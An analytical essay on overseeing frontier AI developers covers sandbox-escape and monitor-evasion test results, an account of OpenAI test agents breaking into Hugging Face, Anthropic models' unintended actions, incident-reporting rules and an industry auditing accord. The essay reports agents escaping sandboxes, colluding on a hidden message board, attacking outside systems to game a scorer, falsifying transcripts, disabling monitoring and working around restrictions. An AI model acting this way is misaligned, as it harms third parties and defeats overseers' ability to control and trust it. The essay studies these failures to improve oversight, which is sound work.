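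The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should depend mainly on this kind of evidence. It would keep pre-release testing but rely more on releasing models in stages, collecting live data, handling incidents well and repeatedly renewing permission to operate. This approach resembles a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which covers how controls worked over a period. The approach suits a model whose test behavior is hard to interpret, provided early mistakes are small enough to recover from.

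AISI's sandbox experiment gives some idea of how well monitors perform. Researchers told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach and do. A monitor examined the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网.

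The 45 percent applies only to runs in which the model tried to get out. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the model still refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it got out unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. These figures measure what a model could do when told to, so they don't predict how often one would try unprompted.

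AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had drawn on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. A company that relies on monitoring should retest its monitors against each new model, because a detection rate from last year's model may be far too optimistic.

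### Putting the argument in writing

When there are several imperfect kinds of evidence, someone has to explain how they fit together. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organized much like one. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight numbered claims, some with subclaims.

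The third claim is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, an examination of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. If test awareness makes the alignment tests worthless, the other three kinds of evidence remain, although experience with earlier models may depend partly on similar tests.

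Anthropic deals separately with misalignment that appears only in some circumstances, which is the kind tests are most likely to miss. It argues that the expected harm from such misalignment is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. This argument relies more on monitoring than the third claim does, so AISI's findings about weakening monitors count against it more. With an ordinary risk rating, a reader could not trace a new finding to the part of the argument it affects.

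Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that test awareness may be more common than it believes and that its models may be better at acting covertly than it thinks.

Like the starting point of an attestation, a safety case is management's own account, so someone outside the company needs to challenge it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report, so they could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not independently check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. After Anthropic's announcement about giving independent evaluators more access, METR expects different terms for future reviews.

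If a safety case's conclusion changes when the evidence does, that is one sign it is more than paperwork. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low", though higher than for previous models. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment to "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about what models had done during cybersecurity evaluations.

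## Failures inside the labs before release

The disclosures behind Anthropic's higher risk rating concerned models that developers were still testing. A launch review comes too late to prevent harm during testing. The photo company's album feature could not reach strangers before its release, but in 2026 models at OpenAI and Anthropic interfered with other organizations' systems while running internally.

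### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. Each AI agent received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but some found a way onto the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face and took login credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

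OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

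Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, but many had received a task that could not be done. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to work out the hidden codes without hacking anything, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the codes were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

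Compliance officers see similar behavior when employees with an impossible sales target start inventing customers. As in a company, some refused to take part. These agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and left.

The investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the scope left out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The outside evidence of what the agents did is therefore good, but the account of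 what the staff did comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI's staff knew and when

An ordinary compliance program would have offered five chances to prevent the break-in or limit the damage: approving the test, restricting access, monitoring, escalating warnings and notifying the people affected.

OpenAI should have looked harder at the missing safeguards before approving the test. It had a good reason to turn off filters that block hacking in a test of hacking. But the test also left out the standing instructions to stay within bounds that come with OpenAI's products. When OpenAI later ran the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. An approver could have asked which safeguards might stay on without spoiling the measurement. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules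 on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were unclear about this.

Limits on the agents' access depended too much on one server, which supplied the agents with software packages. Many agents shared a single login to the server, and it could reach the internet. Security programs have long advised giving each user narrow permissions and never relying on a single barrier. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work.

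OpenAI also had monitors that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior. They covered most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

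An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and escalation was the weakest step. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents that were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. They advised that the test did not need to stop.
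- On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and told its maker about the flaw.
- On July 7, testing resumed. By the next day, agents had built a new message board.

The leaders of the July response did not know how significant the first board was, although colleagues had seen it in May. They treated the crash as a security incident and closed the route the agents had used to take control of the server, but they restarted the tests without understanding the agent behavior that had caused the crash. OpenAI writes that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. At the photo company, an engineer's report would have opened a case that stayed open until someone fixed the cause. A similar record of the May sighting would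 have given the July team a reason to keep the tests shut down.

Under one of OpenAI's fixes, responders to a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, which it was not in June. The staff knew the June alert was genuine, so the new rule would have stopped the run two weeks before the break-in.

OpenAI notified Hugging Face late because it detected the problem late. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's systems came on July 19, and within a day investigators had connected that attack to Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day they made the connection, nine days after the first intrusion, and went public on July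 21.

### Was the attack foreseeable?

In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* called the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed the warning signs. In its technical report, OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

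OpenAI could not have predicted the particular software flaws, which nobody had known about. But all three parts of the "confluence" were visible before July 7. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and staff had seen the message board. This knowledge was scattered among people who didn't put it together, which an escalation route is meant to help them do. The attack was therefore foreseeable for the company, even if no single employee foresaw it.

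The two sides also disagree about who discovered the problem. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says the company discovered the problem through its own alert on July 19 and then contacted Hugging Face. No court has ruled on any of this.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's reply that every major lab faces the same challenge. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. But the fact that other labs have the same problem doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

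The lawsuit may also make labs less willing to disclose problems. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A lab that had kept quiet would have given the state less to use. Similarly, a frank assessment of Facebook's privacy program gave the FTC grounds for new restrictions. METR was aware of this problem and writes that it did not want to discourage labs from inviting investigators. It says this affected some judgment calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

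### The false police tip and the misconfigured tests

On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

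A launch review could not have helped here, because Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025. A review of the task itself would have applied, including a question familiar from privacy questionnaires about which outside organizations the task could affect. Anthropic limited access only afterwards, by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Monitoring caught the incident, but two months late. Anthropic could not give notice before detecting the incident, and without notice the police had no way of knowing that the tip came from an AI model.

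The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes another group of incidents to a configuration error. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the error had connected it to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. Another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The same outside partner had built all the tests involved. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

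This is the easiest of the failures for an older program to prevent. Security teams already check their suppliers' work, and a technician can confirm that a sandbox is offline before a test begins by trying to connect to the internet from inside it, without knowing what the model intends. A company that runs thousands of tests could use software to do this check and block any test whose sandbox can connect.

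Anthropic has since automated part of the response. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Detection therefore leads directly to escalation, a connection OpenAI's staff failed to make in June. The monitor might not catch another false tip, though, because a model with permission to use the internet can fill in a police form without escaping its test environment.

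### Rules that begin at release

Most rules for AI, like most product rules, apply when a company offers something to others, so they don't cover internal use. With cars, lawmakers can reasonably wait until the sale, because a car that never leaves the factory can't hit a pedestrian. But an AI agent with a network connection can reach people outside the company long before release, even on its first day of training.

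California's SB 53 covers internal use better than most laws. A large developer's safety framework must address internal use, and the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They could reveal a slow build-up of risk, but they would not have helped in July, when the agents went from a new message board to Hugging Face's servers in three days.

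The EU AI Act mainly covers models that a company has placed on the market. Its preamble exempts a model used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Signatories to the code of practice agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development, but the code builds on the Act and so also starts from models placed on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the Act may not have covered it. The Act would have applied more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI was already selling, but Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity.

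Company frameworks have had a similar weakness. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "high" capability, and requires them during development as well only for models with "critical" capability. After the break-in, OpenAI began to require monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI's next generation, the requirement covers every use with tools. These rules depend on what a model can do and what it has access to, whether or not anyone plans to sell it.

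A lab needs an early check on containment, further checks whenever a model gets new tools or wider access, and someone monitoring between checks with the authority to stop the run. Moving the launch review earlier would not be enough. OpenAI's agents left their first message on the package server on May 12, during training, before the finished model existed. A review before then could have examined the sandbox, the permissions and the plan for stopping the run, but not the model's behavior.

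### What triggers a report

When a company loses control of personal data despite such checks, European privacy law makes it tell the authorities quickly, and often the people affected too. This approach is well tested, and lawmakers have started to write similar rules for AI.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours after the company becomes aware, where feasible | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
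| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident involving a covered model | "Without undue delay" under the Act. Under the code, 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

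Data breach rules and SB 53 differ more in what triggers a report than in when it is due. A data breach is an event that a company can usually recognize, such as a stranger reading a customer file. The company judges afterwards how serious the breach was, and even if it was too minor to report, the company must keep a record that the regulator can inspect. By contrast, three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require death, injury or the realization of a catastrophic risk.

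Nobody died or was injured in the break-in at Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in and excludes the kind of evaluation it was running. That is probably right, though the wording is open to argument. The fourth kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts tests designed to elicit "this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception, so the exemption arguably does not apply. However, METR's investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

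The EU code fits better because it explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. If it applied, OpenAI would have had until about July 25 to report, five days after it determined that its agents were connected to the attack. Under SB 53, the deadline would have been August 4. OpenAI's public statement on July 21 came before both deadlines, but it was voluntary.

Copying privacy law exactly would not work either, because it puts the duty on the organization that held the data, which in this break-in was Hugging Face, the victim. An AI rule has to put the duty on the developer whose agents did the damage, because the developer had the transcripts and knew the most.

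None of the three rules would clearly have required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip. A better rule would apply whenever a developer's model takes an unauthorized action on someone else's system. The developer could establish that from its logs, without deciding whether the model meant harm or how close it came to a catastrophe. It would then have to tell the affected organization promptly, record every case and report the serious ones to a regulator. Minor cases could overwhelm the regulator, so they would stay in the developer's own records. European privacy law already divides cases this way, and the same division should work here.

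### Why reporting carries over well

Incident reporting is arguably the part of the older programs that transfers best. Most of the difficulty in the earlier comparisons came from asking a compliance program to show that a model is safe. For an incident report, investigators only have to establish what a model did, and they can do that from logs even if nobody understands why the model did it. Frontier AI has also lacked a series of smaller failures that a company can learn from before a large one, and incident reports supply it.

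The Hugging Face attack followed weeks of smaller violations, any of which could have prompted a report inside the company. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research project used strangers' exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face. A program that treated this as an incident would have acted more than six weeks before the break-in. This weakens the strongest argument against this ranking, which is that a report comes after the event and so can't undo a catastrophe.

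A company can't report an incident it hasn't detected. The deadlines in the table that run from discovery or awareness don't count the time before the company notices anything, which was most of the delay at OpenAI. Shortening the 15 days to three would have made no difference there. Regulators should therefore ask how long incidents go unnoticed as well as how fast companies report them, and penalize developers that run powerful models without adequate monitoring.

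Labs also have to keep models from tampering with the logs, as a good insider-threat program does with employees. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. These were small, obvious experiments, and investigators saw no case of an agent altering the original records afterward, but a more capable model might tamper more successfully.

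The report then has to reach someone who can use it. Hugging Face could act on one immediately by canceling stolen credentials. California's Office of Emergency Services is used to dealing with fires and earthquakes, and it may have few people who can judge a lab's explanation of why its agents misbehaved. The EU's AI Office is a more natural recipient because it was set up to oversee these models and can demand information from their developers.

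According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the causes of the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Judging by the work at OpenAI, such an investigation requires unedited transcripts, large amounts of computing power and investigators who can return for more data if the first set is incomplete. A regulator would also need the authority to ask about matters OpenAI kept out of METR's scope, starting with why the staff on call let the test continue on June 27.

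## The White House accord: internal controls, outside auditors and boards

METR could investigate OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI invited it in and set the terms. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised the US government more regular scrutiny. Their executives joined President Donald Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft did not sign.

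### What the companies signed

The two-page accord of September 29 asks for four layers of oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
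2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

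The first layer begins during training, so it covers the period before release, which most AI laws miss. The line about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments.

The accord is voluntary. It says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

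The accord contained no dates, but on December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The December list of companies has SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
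| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. Auditors hired that early could point out weak standards while they are still easy to change, but if they help write the standards, they will later be judging their own work.

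According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the deadline, which is weaker than a promise that it will. The statement also describes the outside auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", a broader task than the one in the accord, which was to assess whether the company's controls work.

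### What comes from corporate auditing

Most of this design would be familiar to the directors of any large listed company. Auditors divide responsibility for risk into three lines, and the people who run the controls are the first. The internal team does much of what internal audit does, and the board committee resembles the audit committee that oversees a company's accounts. The accord also keeps the outside auditor separate from the internal team, as in financial auditing.

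The biggest difference from a financial audit is the standard the auditor uses. An accounting firm checks a company's financial statements against a recognized accounting standard that the company did not write. Under the accord, each developer will have its own minimum standards, at least until the signatories agree on common ones. Facebook's first privacy assessor, PwC, used criteria that Facebook had chosen, and the public learned little from its favorable opinion.

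### An internal auditor at an AI developer

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, uses "internal audit" only for the third line, the independent team that reports directly to the board. People often use the term more broadly, for any check that a company does on itself.

Schuett expects an internal audit team to find safety practices that do not work and to give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. Whistleblowers could also take their concerns to the team. Studies of other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, although this may be because well-run companies are more likely to invest in it.

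The work starts with a plan. The head of internal audit ranks the company's risks and proposes what to examine over the next year, and the board approves the list. Suppose the list at an AI lab includes the containment of models during hacking tests. Gomez and colleagues divide the information auditors might need into four kinds, which for this audit would have the following uses:

- Organization charts and policies show who has the authority to stop a test.
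- Procedures and system documents show how the sandbox and the monitors are supposed to work.
- Interviews and incident records show what the staff did the last time an alert went off.
- Logs and access to the live systems let the auditors check for themselves, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox.

Auditors who rely on documents alone can be misled. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing had documented its procedures, but audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them. If a lab withholds technical information, its internal auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

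Before the Hugging Face break-in, a competent audit could have found that OpenAI's monitors did not cover its hacking tests. The auditor would only have had to compare a list of risky tests with a list of monitored ones.

But auditors could not have stopped the attack once it was underway. Even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues recommend for emerging risks take six to eight weeks. A review begun at the June 27 alert would have ended on August 8 at the earliest, almost four weeks after the break-in. Audits can help before an attack by showing that an alarm is missing or that nobody has the authority to respond to it.

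Most companies audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so a lab on an annual schedule could release three models between audits. A yearly check may be enough for decision rights and board oversight, which change slowly. Monitoring and access controls need more frequent checks, some of them automated. But somebody then has to audit the automated tools, and every additional audit takes time from the safety staff it is meant to support.

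The company also has to decide whether to use its own employees or an outside firm for internal audit. Employees know the systems and can review sensitive material without taking it outside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it knows less about the lab and needs access to its secrets. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists. A developer that has to form a team by December 31 could also start with an outside firm and move the work in-house later. The British bank Monzo outsourced its whole internal audit function in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

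Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors are good enough to recognize a bad practice. Finding such auditors is the most serious problem for frontier AI, because few people understand both auditing and the models.

### Three questions an auditor could answer

A lab could be called "audited" after an auditor checked whether it followed its safety framework, whether the framework is adequate, or whether the model is safe. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish reviews of compliance from reviews of adequacy. Determining whether the model is safe is much harder than either.

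| Question | Skills the auditor needs | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its framework? | Auditing, and enough knowledge of AI to understand the commitments | Policies, decision records, interviews and samples of logs |
| Is the framework adequate? | Risk management, and expertise in dangers such as biological weapons or cyberattack | The company's threat models, test methods and incident records, and its reasons for choosing its thresholds |
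| Is the model safe? | Model evaluation, red-teaming and interpretability | The model with and without its safeguards, its internal activity, and its training records |

The break-in shows how much an audit's result can depend on whether it tests compliance with a framework or the framework's adequacy. In early July, an auditor checking compliance with OpenAI's framework might have found nothing wrong with the hacking tests, because the framework required safeguards during development only at the "critical" level. An auditor assessing the framework's adequacy would have asked what protected other companies during the test.

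An auditor can sometimes answer part of the adequacy question without seeing the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, METR reviewed the company's tests of whether someone could retrain the model to make it dangerous. Gomez and colleagues note that METR recommended improvements after examining only the methods, without access to the model's weights.

Auditors need the most sensitive access to answer the safety question. OpenAI gave the evaluator Apollo Research limited, temporary access to the private reasoning of two models so it could look for signs of scheming. Such access helps, but as long as models can recognize tests, an auditor can honestly report only which tests a model passed and how informative those tests are.

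The accord's third layer mostly addresses the first question and partly the second, because a control can run as designed and still fail to contain a model. The White House's phrase "monitor model safety" sounds more like the third question. Auditors should state at the top of every report which question they answered. Otherwise, a customer could read "the company followed its procedures" as "the model is safe".

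### What an outside review could involve

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could review a developer's compliance. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have experience with compliance reviews and sensitive information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had not done compliance reviews when the paper was written. An accounting firm could hire an evaluator as a subcontractor to provide the technical knowledge. Law firms are good at interviewing witnesses, and attorney-client privilege may keep their findings confidential, which would protect the company but make the review less useful to everyone else.

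Safety frameworks contain many commitments that are too vague for a reviewer to pass or fail, so Homewood and colleagues suggest translating them into controls that can be checked. For example, a company that promises its safety case will stay accurate after release could name two employees to monitor it, review possible threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. The reviewer can test a random selection of these controls. As in privacy programs, the company may then treat the promise as kept even if the safety case is out of date.

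Homewood and colleagues combine the options into three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Documents such as organization charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily operations, models and technical systems |
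| Measured against | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

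They consider the first two levels realistic for a leading developer's first review. But the minimalist version would not serve the accord's purpose, because an organization chart cannot show that a control is working. A company could still truthfully announce a review by an outside auditor. The signatories could prevent this by making the second level their common minimum.

Labs have good reason to be careful about access. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a configuration error during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. A lab can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, logging every file they open and keeping the most sensitive material in a supervised room.

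Employees may also hold back because they fear retaliation or worry that a written finding will help someone sue the company, as California has since sued OpenAI. Private interviews and strong whistleblower protections would help. Some employees may tell an outside reviewer things they have not told their managers.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, supports outside audits but thinks the accord leaves a "critical gap". In *Schellman CEO*, written for Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess an AI company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm might assess controls it helped a lab design, or accept a scope that leaves out the largest risks.

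Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, defined criteria, independent checks on auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, so it would probably benefit from such rules. But researchers have tested what happens when companies hire their own auditors, so the criticism does not depend on Desai's word.

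In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chose and paid an auditor, who visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Despite these safeguards, factories could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

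Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. They randomly chose half of the factories in each region for a new system with four changes:

1. The experiment randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom the factory had to use.
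2. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical team repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning the factories.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the difference.

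Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and the factories with the highest readings improved the most. These factories faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Still, the experiment provides much stronger evidence than the usual comparison of companies that chose different auditors.

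The results support Desai's concern but suggest the proposed remedies may be too weak. Gujarat already certified its auditors, yet many filed false reports. US financial auditing has a stronger safeguard, an oversight body created in 2002 that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Even there, companies usually choose and pay their own auditors.

The six AI companies could copy much of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let a body they do not control assign auditors from a list vetted for security. A second team could repeat a random sample of the checks, such as whether a sandbox is offline. Repeating checks would work less well for judging whether a model is safe, because there is no instrument for measuring deception. The market is also much smaller than Gujarat's, and an evaluator with only six possible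 clients has a lot to lose by offending one of them. Taking the choice of auditor away from the companies might therefore matter even more than it did in Gujarat.

### A promise without penalties

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce AI's harms.

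The government argues that cooperating with AI companies works better than regulating them. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for cooperation. Trump argued that the models are so complex that outsiders have great difficulty examining them, and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad uses. Duball points out that Trump left out the FTC.

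The companies presented the accord as a first step. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said "this is a start" and stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more guarded, saying that AI has "very real risks" and that the ways to address them were still under discussion.

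The best argument for the accord is speed. Congress is deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in technology had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. The companies agreed on dates just over nine weeks after signing the accord, while the FTC has spent more than three and a half years trying to change its order against Meta. Lawmakers could also learn from early audits which requirements are practical before making any of them binding.

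The record of voluntary promises is mixed. Researchers found public evidence for only about half of what companies promised the White House in 2023. The new promises are easier to check because they have dates. From January 1, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. Other laws may also give the promises some force. A company that falsely claimed to have audited controls might violate California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

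But Gujarat's factories probably became cleaner because they expected a regulator to act on what honest auditors reported. Under the accord, a damning report goes to a committee of the company's own board, and no outside authority has to receive it. Much therefore depends on whether directors and executives will listen to bad news from their own staff.

On the day the companies signed the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had not heeded staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. Duball writes that, according to company emails described by the newspaper, executives wanted faster testing and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. An internal audit team would have given those employees another route to the board, but only if it was independent enough to take up a concern that executives found inconvenient.

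The accord's board committees could test this at their first meetings in January. Each could ask for every serious objection that safety and security staff raised in the past year and what management did about each one. The directors should also speak to some of those employees without their managers in the room.
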